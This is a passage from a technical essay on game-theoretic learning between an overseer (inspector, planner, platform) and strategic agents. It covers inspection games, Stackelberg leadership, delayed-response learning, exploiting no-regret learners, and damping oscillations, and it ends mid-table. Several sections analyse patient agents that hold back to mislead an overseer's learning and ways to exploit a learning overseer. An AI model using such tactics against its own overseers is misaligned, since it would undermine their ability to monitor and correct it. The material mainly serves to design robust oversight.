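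A fixed epoch length can be enough if the agents improve by small steps and start each epoch where they ended the last. For example, suppose each step removes at least 5 per cent of the agents' remaining excess loss, and the steepest curvature of their loss is ten times the shallowest. The theorem then requires about 45 steps per epoch.

A reactive overseer reaches its best response before the agents change their behavior again. If the agents evaluate their behavior by its results after that response, and have no regret by this measure, both sides' average losses approach those at the equilibrium in which the agents lead. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who log off together so that the platform's algorithm raises fares, and then log back on.

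The overseer may prefer to follow, because both sides can do better when the agents lead. In one example, a decision-maker uses linear regression to predict an outcome from people's features, and people want high predictions. They can shift their features by up to 2 units without changing the true outcome. If the decision-maker leads, people shift by the full 2 units whatever the rule, so the decision-maker cuts the weights on the features to a fifth of their true values. If the true weight vector has length 1, manipulation then raises both the average prediction and the decision-maker's loss by 0.4. If the people lead, they learn that large shifts make the decision-maker rely less on the features, so they stop at 1 unit. The decision-maker then only halves the weights, and manipulation raises the average prediction by 0.5 and the loss by 0.25.

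For logistic regression that sorts cases into good and bad, Zrnic and colleagues similarly prove that neither side does worse when the agents lead. In their model, only the bad cases manipulate their features, as a violator might disguise a false claim. They simulated 100 cases over 50,000 epochs, with the faster side updating 200 times per epoch. When bad cases could shift by 2 units and made up half or nine-tenths of the total, both sides had clearly lower losses with the agents leading. When bad cases could shift by only 1 unit, or made up only a tenth of the total, the equilibrium was the same whichever side led. Even then, both sides generally did better during the run if the agents led. The pattern was similar when the simulations penalized larger shifts instead of capping them.

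These simulations check the theory under its own assumptions, with both sides using algorithms that the researchers chose. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), which also varies the two sides' relative speed, summarises the finding as lower risk for both sides when the decision-maker updates faster. That summary is too general for enforcement. In the regression examples, a bad case stays bad whatever the rule, and the agents choose only how to disguise it. In the inspection game, the agent chooses whether to violate, so an overseer that leads can prevent violations.

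### Being slow is not enough

When both sides of the inspection game follow replicator dynamics but the overseer learns a hundred times more slowly than the agent, the orbits still close, as they do at equal speeds. If the violation rate starts at 0.40 and the inspection rate at 0.25, the violation rate still ranges from 0.07 to 0.40, but the inspection rate now moves only between 0.23 and 0.27. A cycle takes about 84 time units instead of 8.8.

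Starting at (0.20, 0.50) is much worse. The agent complies almost completely for about 240 time units while the overseer slowly reduces its inspections from 50 to 8 per cent. The agent then violates at nearly every opportunity for about 60 units before inspections catch up. The average violation rate is still 20 per cent.

This overseer is slow but short-sighted, because it inspects less whenever recent inspections have lost money. The proactive overseer of Zrnic and colleagues compares policies by their results after the agents have responded, so it can learn that an unprofitable inspection rate is worth keeping. To lead, an overseer needs to keep its policy fixed long enough for the agents to respond, and then judge the policy by the results.

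### Holding the rate above break-even

In the running game, an overseer that leads can hold y slightly above g/p = 0.25. The agent then has no reason to violate. To see what this is worth, suppose that each violation does harm h to the overseer, whether or not an inspection catches it. The harm doesn't depend on whether the overseer inspects, so it leaves the mixed equilibrium and the replicator dynamics unchanged. With h = 5, the payoffs per round are:

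| | Violation rate | Inspection rate | Agent's payoff | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side leads (mixed equilibrium) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| Overseer leads | 0 | just above 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Agent leads | just below 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | −1 |

If the agent leads, it violates just rarely enough that inspections don't pay, and so it is never caught.

The overseer makes fewer inspections by keeping its inspection rate y close to 0.25, but the agent then learns slowly. At y = 0.30, the agent loses 0.2 on average per violation, so once violations are rare, their rate halves in about 3.5 time units. At y = 0.26, the agent loses only 0.04 per violation, and the rate takes 17 units to halve. Starting from a violation rate of 0.20, the agent commits five times as many violations on the way to compliance at y = 0.26 as it does at y = 0.30. With h = 5, the savings from fewer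 inspections take about 420 time units to make up for the extra violations.

An inspection rate close to break-even also leaves little room for the agent's errors. Suppose an agent observes 100 rounds and violates if it counts fewer than 25 inspections. At y = 0.26, it wrongly concludes that violating is worthwhile 37 per cent of the time, and the overseer loses an average of 1.6 a round. At y = 0.30, the error rate is 11 per cent and the loss is 0.70. The loss is smallest, at 0.38, when y is about 0.37. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies this problem for followers who learn a leader's strategy from a limited sample. It constructs commitments that are robust to sampling errors and finds that both sides benefit when the leader's strategy is easier to learn, even though they don't cooperate. But it assumes the followers already believe the leader is committed.

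The overseer may find it hard to convince the agent that inspections will continue, because once the agent complies, the overseer would do better in the short run to stop inspecting. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) consider an overseer that checks from time to time whether an agent is still complying. If the overseer can't commit to an inspection policy in advance, it gets the most compliance by inspecting at fixed intervals. If it can, random inspections work better because they make it easier to give the agent a reason to comply.

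### What the overseer gains from leading

Leading reduces violations only if the overseer cares enough about harm. Suppose the overseer earns rewards for catches and loses nothing from violations (h = 0). At a rate just above 0.25, it loses 0.25 a round and catches nobody. At a rate just below 0.25, the agent always violates and the overseer gains 0.25 × 4 = 1 a round, so it prefers to let the agent violate every time.

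With harm h, this second policy yields 1 − h, so deterrence is better when −0.25 > 1 − h, or h > 1.25. In general, deterrence is better when h > rg/p, meaning that the harm from a violation exceeds the average reward for catches. The inspection cost k drops out because the overseer inspects about a quarter of the time under either policy.

When h is exactly 1.25, the overseer gets −0.25 from either policy and also from the mixed equilibrium. At this level of harm, the rescaling in the fourth section turns the overseer's payoffs into those of a zero-sum game, where players gain nothing by committing to their probabilities in advance.

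The penalty matters again when the overseer leads. Doubling it to 8 lowers the break-even inspection rate to 0.125 and the required harm to 0.625, so an overseer with h = 1 would switch from tolerating all violations to deterring them. A larger reward for catches has the opposite effect. Raising r from 5 to 8 raises the required harm from 1.25 to 2, so an overseer with h = 1.5 would stop deterring and let the agent violate. In 2004, Andreozzi described this paradox for an inspection game in which the inspector leads and stronger incentives to enforce the law make violations more frequent.

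The effect is smoother if the agents differ. Take the varied population from the third section, where gains from a violation range from 0 to 2. When an overseer with h = 2 leads, it inspects 40 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent of agents violate. If its reward per catch rises from 5 to 8, it inspects 34 per cent of the time, and violations rise to 31 per cent. At the mixed equilibrium, the same change would reduce violations from 20 to 12.5 per cent.

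Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, find a similar limit on delegating enforcement. As monitoring increases, detections first rise, then fall because fewer people offend. Enforcers whose pay depends on detections will therefore keep monitoring below the level that reduces detections. An organisation that wants its auditors to deter violations should be careful about paying them per detection.

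### A patient inspector

A patient overseer may not need a formal commitment. In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, Andreozzi (2010) studies one long-lived inspector facing a population of short-lived, imperfectly rational offenders. He shows that a forward-looking inspector gets the same payoff as one who can commit to an inspection probability. In a working paper with the same title, Andreozzi (2008) adds that a forward-looking inspector may tolerate more violations than a short-sighted one.

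The running game shows how both can be true. Suppose the agents follow replicator dynamics and the overseer plans ahead, discounting later payoffs at a rate δ per time unit. It should first move the violation rate to a target as quickly as possible, by inspecting everyone or no one. It should then hold the inspection rate at exactly 0.25, which keeps the violation rate where it is. The target depends on the harm and on the overseer's patience:

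| Discount rate δ | Violation rate if h = 0 | Violation rate if h = 1.25 | Violation rate if h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 20% | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 20% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 45% | 20% | 5% |
| Only the present counts | 20% | 20% | 20% |

As the overseer becomes more patient, its payoff approaches what it would get by committing to a strategy. If it is rewarded only for catches, it waits for violations to spread and then inspects just enough to keep them from falling. If violations do enough harm, it first reduces them and then keeps deterring them.

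The overseer's patience matters only relative to how fast the agents learn. If they learn ten times more slowly, a discount rate of 0.1 has the same effect as a rate of 1, and the target at h = 5 rises from 0.6 to 5 per cent. The overseer bears the burden of deterrence now but benefits later. In the model in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020), a player who keeps to a commitment eventually gets good results, but followers may learn so slowly that even a patient player's discounted payoff is no better than in the player's worst equilibrium of the one-round game.

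### An overseer that responds at once

An overseer that reacts much faster than the agents can also end the cycle, though usually without eliminating violations. In *Inspection and crime prevention*, a population learns by imitation, while a single inspector sees the current crime rate and immediately chooses the best level of enforcement. Each additional inspection costs more than the last. The paper proves that the mixed equilibrium is stable under these conditions.

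Suppose the running game's overseer has a total inspection cost of 2y² instead of y. The marginal cost at an inspection rate of 0.25 is still 1, so the equilibrium stays at (0.20, 0.25). The overseer's best response to a violation rate x is y = 1.25x, up to a maximum of 1. When violations move above or below 0.20, inspections move in the same direction and push violations back. Because inspections respond without lag, they never keep rising after violations have started to fall, and small disturbances halve in 0.9 time units.

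If the agents acted together, they could use this overseer's speed to lead. By reducing their violations to 0.10, they would halve inspections to 0.125 and gain 0.05 a round instead of 0. As in the regression examples, restraint makes the overseer's response milder. With h = 1.4, the overseer would lose 0.109 a round by following and 0.125 by leading with deterrence, so both sides would prefer the agents to lead. With h = 5, it would lose 0.47 by following, so deterrence would be clearly better. One offender among thousands cannot lead this way, because his restraint hardly changes the overall rate.

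*Inspection and crime prevention* also considers an inspector who plans ahead, and finds an equilibrium at the same rates as for the short-sighted one. This is consistent with Andreozzi's result because of the payoffs in this model. An escaped violator's gain is the inspector's loss, and a caught violator's fine is the inspector's gain. The harm is therefore exactly rg/p, the level at which the table above gives 20 per cent for every degree of patience. The paper describes the equilibrium as an unstable saddle point, meaning that most paths satisfying its equations lead away from it, but an inspector who chooses the right initial level of enforcement can still follow a path to it.

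If additional inspections become cheaper as enforcement grows, planning ahead can produce cycles. The inspector then prefers to enforce very little when crime is low and strictly when it is high. The paper argues that crime can get out of control in the long run because the inspector discounts the future.

Social norms can make the agents' response hard to reverse. In one version of the model, people feel worse about committing a crime when few others do, so the same fine can sustain either a low or a high crime rate. An authority can lower the fine step by step with little increase in crime, until one more cut causes a sudden jump. Restoring the old fine then does not bring crime back down, because the norm that kept it low has gone. An overseer that leads by trying one policy after another should therefore not assume that it can undo each trial.

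### When neither side knows the other's speed

Zrnic and colleagues assume that the overseer can measure how quickly the agents adapt. They suggest that a large platform could estimate this from how quickly its data shift. But once agents have adapted to a fixed rule, the data stop shifting, and fast and slow learners look the same. To tell them apart, the overseer has to change its rule and watch how quickly the agents respond.

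Even then, an agent may not learn at a single speed. The exploring agent in the second section noticed tighter enforcement far sooner than relaxed enforcement. An overseer that revises its policy every 50 rounds would be slow enough to lead such an agent after tightening enforcement, but after relaxing enforcement it would judge the new policy before the agent had adapted to it.

Such errors affect the overseer's next decision. The regret bound of Zrnic and colleagues includes a term for how far the agents' behavior is from their best response. If this distance doesn't shrink, the term grows in proportion to the number of epochs, and the bound no longer guarantees that average regret goes to zero. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) finds the same dependence in a method for aligning AI models, where the follower's remaining error directly affects the costs that the leader uses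 to update.

A developer who controls both sides can reduce this problem by setting both sides' learning rates. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses schedules that keep the leader slow enough for the follower to track its best response. A tax authority can slow its own revisions, but it can't set how fast taxpayers learn.

If both sides can choose their speed, both may try to lead by waiting. Zrnic and colleagues note that this could prevent any interaction. In the running game with h = 5, leading raises the agent's payoff by 0.20 a round and the overseer's by 0.75, compared with the mixed equilibrium. Suppose the agent keeps violating at a rate of 0.20, hoping that inspections will stop, while the overseer keeps inspecting at a rate of 0.30, hoping that violations will stop. The agent then loses 0.04 a round and the overseer loses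 1.

The overseer's one advantage in this standoff is that it can inspect more without lowering its average payoff. At a violation rate of 0.20, its average gain from catching violations equals its loss from inspecting. If it inspects every round, the agent's average loss rises from 0.04 to 0.6 a round. Once the agent complies, the overseer can return to an inspection rate of 0.30, but it must not stop inspecting altogether.

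## Agents that anticipate the overseer's learning

An agent may comply at an inspection rate of 0.30 because violations lose money at that rate. It may also comply to influence the rate it will face next month. Most of the agents discussed so far have learned from the past without considering what their own conduct teaches the overseer. A patient agent that knows the overseer is learning may give up a gain today so that the overseer learns something false.

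### The ratchet effect

Economists know this problem from planned economies. A planner knows less than a factory's managers about how much the factory can produce, so the planner watches its output and demands more after a good year. Managers who expect this produce less than they could. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) analyses this *ratchet effect* for a planner who can't commit in advance to how they will revise the incentive scheme.

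Suppose a factory is either weak or strong. Producing y units costs a weak factory y²/2 and a strong one y²/4. The planner pays 1 per unit and charges a fixed fee of 0.5. A weak factory does best by producing 1 unit, for a profit of 0. A strong factory does best by producing 2 units, for a profit of 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The planner then revises the fee for a second period. If the factory produced 2 units, the planner knows that it is strong and raises the fee to 1, which takes its whole profit. If a strong factory produced only 1 unit and the planner believes it is weak, the fee stays at 0.5. Holding back lowers the factory's first-period profit from 0.5 to 0.25 but lets it earn 0.5 instead of 0 in the second period, so it is worthwhile if the factory values second-period profit more than half as much as first-period profit.

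A planner who knows this won't take low output as proof that a factory is weak. In an earlier version of the paper, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) show that strong factories reveal themselves if they care little about the future and always hold back if they care a great deal. In between, they hold back just often enough to leave the planner in doubt. In the example, if half of all factories are strong and each unit of money paid out costs society an extra half unit, strong factories always reveal themselves when the weight on the second period is below 0.5 and never do when it is above 0.62.

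The planner can discourage factories from holding back by paying more per unit. If the weight on the second period is 0.9, strong factories reveal themselves only at a price of at least 1.34 per unit, whereas the best price with a single period would be 0.90. The planner may pay this premium to learn which factories are strong, but may do better by letting them hold back.

Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, consider a principal who sees an agent's cost or profit but not the ability and effort behind it. They find that no first-period scheme, however much it pays, leads agents of every ability to reveal how able they are. In the published version, Tirole and Laffont (1988), short-term contracts govern the whole relationship, and the agent may quit when the principal changes the terms.

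An overseer that looks for the lowest effective inspection rate faces the same difficulty. Suppose it tries a rate of 0.10 for one round and will keep that rate if the agent complies. A short-sighted agent violates, which gains it 0.6 on average and shows the overseer that 0.10 is too low. An agent that complies gives up 0.6 now but can gain 0.6 on average in every later round by violating. If it values each round at 0.9 times the one before, these later gains are worth 0.6 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 5.4, nine times what it gave up. The overseer's records would look the same for this agent as for the slow learner in the third section, which complied during a short trial because it had not noticed the lower rate.

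### Making the evidence wait

The patient agent's sacrifice is worthwhile because the overseer reacts quickly. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) propose that the overseer wait before using what it observes.

In their model, the overseer commits to a learning procedure at the start, and the agent knows this procedure. In each round, the overseer chooses a policy, the agent sees it and responds, and the overseer sees the response. The overseer doesn't know the agent's payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies payoffs t rounds ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. A discount factor of 0.9 can represent impatience or a 10 per cent chance that the agent will leave after each round.

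A procedure is *D-delayed* if the overseer's policy in any round depends only on what happened at least D rounds earlier. Whatever the agent does now can then affect its payoffs only from D rounds ahead. Even if it gained the maximum of 1 in every round from then on, the total would be worth

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + γ^(D+2) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ)

The agent therefore earns at most γ^D/(1 − γ) less in the present round than a short-sighted agent would, so the overseer can treat it as a short-sighted agent that makes small errors.

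For γ = 0.9 and a largest worthwhile sacrifice of 0.01, D must satisfy 0.9^D/0.1 ≤ 0.01, or 0.9^D ≤ 0.001. This gives D ≥ 65.6, so the overseer has to wait 66 rounds. Haghtalab and colleagues give a simpler formula, ln(1/((1 − γ) × 0.01))/(1 − γ), which slightly overestimates the wait at 70 rounds.

| Discount factor γ | Delay for a sacrifice of at most 0.1 | Delay for a sacrifice of at most 0.01 |
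|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 rounds | 8 rounds |
| 0.9 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 917 |

The required delay depends far more on the agent's patience than on the precision the overseer wants. Raising the agent's discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it ten times as patient and the delay about fourteen times as long, while making the precision target ten times as strict adds only 22 rounds at γ = 0.9.

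The same bound applies to the running game, because the agent can always get 0 by complying and never gets more than 1. In the trial of the 0.10 rate, a delay of 22 rounds reduces the value of the later gains to just under 0.6. The agent then does better by violating during the trial, and the overseer learns that 0.10 is too low. The delay applies only to changes of policy, so the overseer can still penalise a violation as soon as it finds one.

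Haghtalab and colleagues' method is unnecessary when each agent appears only once, as in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, because no applicant then gains by misleading the firm about later applicants. It is also less useful to an overseer with selective labels, because it assumes that the overseer sees the agent's response in every round.

### What waiting costs

The simplest way to create a delay is to run D copies of a learning procedure, with each copy handling every D-th round. Each copy then uses only feedback that is at least D rounds old, but it learns from a small share of the evidence and repeats the other copies' early mistakes. The total regret can therefore be D times as large. Regret here accounts for the agent's response to each policy, as it did for Das and colleagues in the third section.

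Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this overhead by letting the overseer revise its policy in batches. Between revisions, the overseer uses the best policy it has found so far or gathers several kinds of evidence at once. Their bounds depend on H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of rounds the agent looks ahead. The last column below assumes H = 10 and ten targets or features, and omits constants.

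| Overseer's problem | Growth of total regret over T rounds | Size after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting n targets from an attacker | n(log T + H) | 240 |
| Setting prices for a returning buyer whose valuation varies | √T + H | 1,010 |
| Classifying cases with d features that agents can alter | H^(1/4) √d T^(3/4) | 178,000 |

In the pricing problem, the agent's patience barely increases the overseer's loss compared with facing a short-sighted buyer. In the classification problem, it multiplies the regret by about 1.8, and the average loss is still 0.18 per round after a million rounds. Haghtalab and colleagues also give a bound for any game with finitely many actions. The bound grows only with powers of log T, but it contains the cube of the number of the overseer's actions.

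These bounds don't show how long an overseer might have to wait to learn a single number. Haghtalab and colleagues adapt binary search to find the most a buyer will pay. If the overseer in the running game saw every violation, it could look for the break-even rate of 0.25 in the same way. It tests the middle of the range in which the rate might lie. A violation suggests that the break-even rate is in the upper half, and compliance suggests that it is in the lower half. But a patient agent's response may be misleading when the tested rate is near the break-even rate, so the overseer also keeps the quarter of the range just across the midpoint, and each test shrinks the range by a quarter instead of a half.

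Narrowing the range from 1 to less than 0.01 takes 17 tests, where an ordinary binary search needs 7. The wait after each test grows from 22 rounds to 66, because later tests need more exact responses. The whole search takes about 750 rounds, compared with 7 for a short-sighted agent. Meanwhile, the overseer can inspect at the top of the remaining range, so it loses less and less by waiting.

The overseer also needs to know how patient the agent is. If it doesn't know, it can run several searches in parallel, with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and use the searches with long delays to correct those with short ones. For the problem of protecting targets, this multiplies the part of the regret that comes from the agent's patience by about log T.

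### Learners that an opponent can exploit

If the agent doesn't discount the future, 1/(1 − γ) is infinite and no delay is long enough to protect the overseer. The protection then has to come from the overseer's learning rule. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies how much a player can gain against an opponent known to be a no-regret learner when both sides value all rounds equally.

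They compare the player's result with its *leader's value*, the most it could earn by committing to fixed probabilities while the learner played a best response. Against any no-regret learner, the player can earn almost this much by acting as a leader in every round. Against some standard learners it can earn more, as in this game (the player's payoff comes first, then the learner's):

| | Left | Middle | Right |
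|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The player's value as leader is 0. If the player commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner chooses Middle and the player loses 2. Otherwise, the player gets at most 0 on average, however the learner responds.

Now suppose the player chooses Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, while the learner always chooses the action with the highest total so far. The learner chooses Left during the first half, by the end of which Left has a total of 50. After 50 rounds of Bottom, this lead is gone and the learner switches to Right. Middle would now be better, but its total is still −450 because of the early rounds, and it doesn't catch up until the end. The player earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, or 0.9 a round over the whole game.

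The learner's regret is nevertheless zero, because it earned a total of 0 and no single action played throughout would have earned more. Its mistake shows only in its *swap regret*. To calculate this, we take the rounds in which the learner played a given action and find the most it could have gained by playing one other action in all of them. We do this for each action, add the gains, and divide by the total number of rounds. Here, replacing Right with Middle would have earned 450 more, so the average swap regret is 0.45.

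Deng and colleagues prove that no player can earn more than its leader's value in the long run against a *no-swap-regret learner*, whose average swap regret approaches zero. They also prove that some games allow a player to exceed this value against any *mean-based* learner, one that almost always chooses an action with nearly the highest total past payoff. Common versions of multiplicative weights and EXP3 are mean-based, so an overseer that uses one of them to choose among three or more thresholds may be exploitable. But Deng and colleagues show only that such games exist, and leave open whether and how one can compute the best way to exploit a learner.

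Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains why no-swap-regret learners resist this. Such a learner keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it played Right. That record contains only rounds of Bottom, so Middle quickly looks better than Right, whatever happened during the first half. A method by Blum and Mansour turns any no-regret learner into a no-swap-regret learner, so an overseer can convert an existing algorithm instead of designing a new one.

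A no-regret learner with only two actions also has small swap regret, because the gain from swapping the two actions throughout is the sum of its regrets against always playing one action and always playing the other. In the running game, an agent facing a no-regret overseer can therefore average at most 0.20 a round, the amount the previous section gave for an agent that leads. This protection is limited, because the overseer still gets −1 if h = 5.

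The protection may also take a long time to arrive. Hartline gives a game in which the player has a leader's value of 0, but the learner loses only, say, 0.01 by choosing the action the player prefers. While the learner's average swap regret is still 0.005, the player may earn 0.5 a round. An agent can therefore gain a lot from a small remaining error by its overseer.

Low swap regret is both necessary and sufficient to limit the other side to about its leader's value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learner without it, there is a game in which the other side earns substantially more. If the players also have private information, Hartline notes, low swap regret is not enough, and the learner needs a stronger guarantee.

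An opponent facing a no-swap-regret learner also has no reason to keep changing its behaviour. According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), the best long-run reply to such a learner is to play the leader's strategy in every round. An overseer that learns this way would thus face a steadier agent, though not necessarily a compliant one.

However, *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that a player can secure its leader's value by abandoning no-swap-regret learning while the other side continues. At least one side therefore gains by doing this unless both already earn about their leader's values. In the running game with h = 5, the averages approach the mixed equilibrium, where both sides earn less than they would by leading, so each has a reason to stop learning and try to lead, as in the standoff that ended the previous section.

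### Learning that takes the other side's learning into account

A player can also look ahead without planning the whole game. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster and colleagues (2018) propose a rule under which an AI agent estimates how its present behaviour will change its opponent's next update, and includes that effect when it updates itself. Unlike ordinary learners, two agents using this rule learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both gain from mutual restraint but each is tempted to cheat.

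In the running game, suppose each side changes its rate by 0.05 times its average gain from violating or inspecting. Raising the violation rate by one unit then raises the inspection rate by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. Each unit increase in the inspection rate lowers the agent's payoff by 4x, so an agent that looks one step ahead subtracts 0.25 × 4x = x from the value of a violation, which becomes 1 − 4y − x instead of 1 − 4y.

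The overseer can also anticipate the agent's learning. Raising the inspection rate by one unit lowers the violation rate by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. Preventing one unit of violation saves the overseer the harm h but loses it ry = 5y in rewards for catches. An overseer that looks ahead therefore adds 0.2(h − 5y) to the usual value of an inspection, 5x − 1. For h = 5, the total is 5x − y.

If both sides keep learning by replicator dynamics but use these adjusted values, the oscillations shrink and the rates settle near these points:

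| Who looks ahead | Violation rate | Inspection rate | Agent's payoff | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (mixed equilibrium, reached only on average) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | −1 |
| Overseer only | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.44 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.002 | −0.42 |

An agent that anticipates the overseer's learning faces fewer inspections but does not commit fewer violations, because an ordinary overseer keeps adjusting until the violation rate returns to 0.20. An overseer with foresight reduces violations by three quarters. It inspects even though most inspections lose money, because it takes into account the violations they will prevent, as an overseer that leads does.

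As with leading, the benefit depends on how much harm violations do. If h is 0, the same rule makes the overseer tolerate a violation rate of 0.25, because more violations bring more rewards for catches. This changes at h = 1.25, where the overseer gained nothing by leading in the previous section.

To look one step ahead, the overseer has to estimate the agent's payoffs and how quickly it learns, and that estimate covers only an ordinary learner's next step. An agent that plans far ahead may hold back during the period the overseer bases its estimate on. Looking one step ahead therefore can't replace a delay or a learning rule with low swap regret.

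### When to be fast and when to be slow

Some of these results favour an overseer that reacts quickly, and others favour one that reacts slowly. They differ in what they assume about the agents and in what the overseer does quickly or slowly.

| Source of the result | Agents | What the overseer does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zrnic and colleagues, fast overseer | Can disguise bad cases but not change them, and learn to allow for the overseer's response | Refits its rule before they adapt again | Both sides can do better |
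| *Inspection and crime prevention* | A large population of imitators | Matches inspections at once to a crime rate it can see | The cycle ends, but violations remain |
| Overseer that leads | Short-sighted, and learn by trial | Keeps each policy until they have adapted | Violations stop, if it cares enough about harm |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | Patient, and know the learning procedure | Waits before using each observation | They respond almost as if short-sighted |

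In Zrnic and colleagues' work, a fast overseer does well because the agents look ahead and so manipulate less. In the trial of the 0.10 rate, the agent restrains itself only temporarily, and the overseer relaxes in response. Reacting quickly to restraint is therefore safe only if the agent must maintain that restraint to keep its reward.

*Inspection and crime prevention* avoids the problem because one offender among thousands hardly affects the overall crime rate, so he would gain nothing from a sacrifice. The result wouldn't apply to one large firm.

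One of the two slow overseers waits to give short-sighted agents time to learn its policy, and the other waits so that a patient agent's present conduct matters less for its future. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that notices a new policy at once requires a delay of 66 rounds in the earlier example, while the exploring agent of the second section, which may not be patient at all, needed about 200 rounds to notice a relaxation. An overseer that doesn't know which kind of agent it faces would have to allow for the longer time.

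Waiting does little harm in the game Haghtalab and colleagues study because the game doesn't change, so the overseer eventually finds a good policy and can keep it. If agents keep discovering new kinds of violation, as in the sixth section, the delay allows more harm each time. With h = 5, an agent that used a new method in every round would do harm of 330 before an overseer with a 66-round delay changed its policy. Reacting at once would prevent most of this harm, but would also let a patient agent influence the policy through its latest action.

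## How an overseer can damp the oscillation

To stop two ordinary learners from cycling, at least one has to adopt a learning rule with *damping*, which is any change that makes the oscillations shrink. Changing the speed of learning or waiting before using new evidence doesn't stop the cycling.

Researchers often test such changes on a simple problem in which one side chooses a number u to minimize the product uv, and the other chooses v to maximize it. The running game has this form near its equilibrium, with u as the violation rate minus 0.20 and v as the inspection rate minus 0.25. The agent gains by lowering u whenever v is positive, and the overseer gains by raising v whenever u is positive. The only point where neither has a reason to move is u = v = 0.

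Suppose both sides move at the same time, with a step of 0.1:

new u = u − 0.1v

new v = v + 0.1u

Squaring and adding these gives 1.01(u² + v²), so each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √1.01. After 100 steps, the distance has grown by 64 per cent.

An *extragradient* update looks one step ahead. Each side works out where both would be after an ordinary step, measures its payoffs there, and then makes its real move from the original point using those measurements:

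new u = u − 0.1(v + 0.1u)

new v = v + 0.1(u − 0.1v)

The squares now add up to 0.9901(u² + v²), so the distance shrinks by 39 per cent over 100 steps. The direction at the trial point leans inwards enough to more than cancel the outward drift of ordinary steps (see the fourth section).

The drawback is that every real move requires a trial move and a second set of measurements. An *optimistic* update avoids this by assuming that the latest change will continue. The first player replaces v with 2v minus the previous v, and the second player does the same with u, so each needs only its own last two observations.

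Under *alternating* updates, the two sides take turns, so the second responds to the first's new position instead of its old one. This prevents the orbit from widening but doesn't shrink it.

| Update | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 |
| Alternating | between 0.95 and 1.05 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | 0.61 |

*Averaging* uses the mean of past play and leaves the cycle unchanged. With alternating updates, the average of v over T steps is the total change in u divided by 0.1T, so after 1,000 steps the average is within about 0.02 of the equilibrium. Averaging is less reliable with simultaneous updates. In this problem, where u and v have no limits, the orbit grows so fast that after 1,000 steps even the average is 1.4 from the equilibrium.

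To benefit from averaging, the overseer has to act on its average policy, which is awkward if the policy is a neural network. Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization* that this means storing a separate model for every step. The average can also be wrong when the stakes vary with the seasons. Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* that time averages can miss the equilibrium even if the equilibrium never moves. For example, if the stakes are always high in the same part of the cycle, play passes through that part quickly and spends longer in the rest, which pulls the average towards the rest.

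### Damping by the overseer alone

Extragradient and optimistic updates, as described above, require both sides to use them. A developer who trains an agent and its monitor together can arrange this, but a tax authority can't choose how taxpayers learn.

An overseer can still damp the cycle alone by responding to the trend in violations as well as their level. Suppose it replaces u in its update with u plus κ times the latest change in u, and the agent keeps making ordinary simultaneous updates. With κ = 0, the orbit widens by 64 per cent in 100 steps, as before. With κ = 1, it stays about the same size, and with κ = 2 it shrinks by about 40 per cent. The overseer overshoots less because it begins to relax while violations are still high but falling. The equilibrium doesn't move, because u is constant there and the extra term is therefore zero.

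Another way is to pull the inspection rate towards a fixed baseline. In the running game, let the overseer add a pull of strength 0.1 towards an inspection rate of 0.5:

x′ = x(1 − x)(1 − 4y)

y′ = y(1 − y)(5x − 1) + 0.1(0.5 − y)

An organisation might do this by moving its inspection plan part of the way back to a standing plan at each revision.

To find where the rates settle, we set both equations to zero. As long as some agents violate and some comply, the first requires 1 − 4y = 0, so y = 0.25. Substituting this into the second gives 0.1875(5x − 1) + 0.025 = 0, so x ≈ 0.173. Damping therefore lowers the equilibrium violation rate from 0.20 to about 0.173 and leaves the equilibrium inspection rate unchanged.

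The equilibrium inspection rate is still 0.25, because the agent's equation hasn't changed. But the pull now constantly pushes inspections up from 0.25 towards 0.5. The rate can stay at 0.25 only if the overseer's losses on inspections push it down equally hard, and inspections lose money only when the violation rate is below 0.20.

Near this resting point, the swings halve in 8.3 time units, slightly less than one cycle. The system also reaches this point from far away, because the pull rules out closed orbits. To show this, we divide both equations by x(1 − x)y(1 − y), which changes the speed of movement but not the path. The undamped terms then preserve area, while the pull shrinks it everywhere. The area inside a closed orbit would have to stay constant, so no closed orbit can exist.

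The choice of baseline matters. The table uses a pull of 0.1 throughout, and its payoffs include a harm of h = 5 per violation, as in the seventh section.

| Baseline inspection rate | Resting violation rate | Overseer's payoff per round | Time for small swings to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
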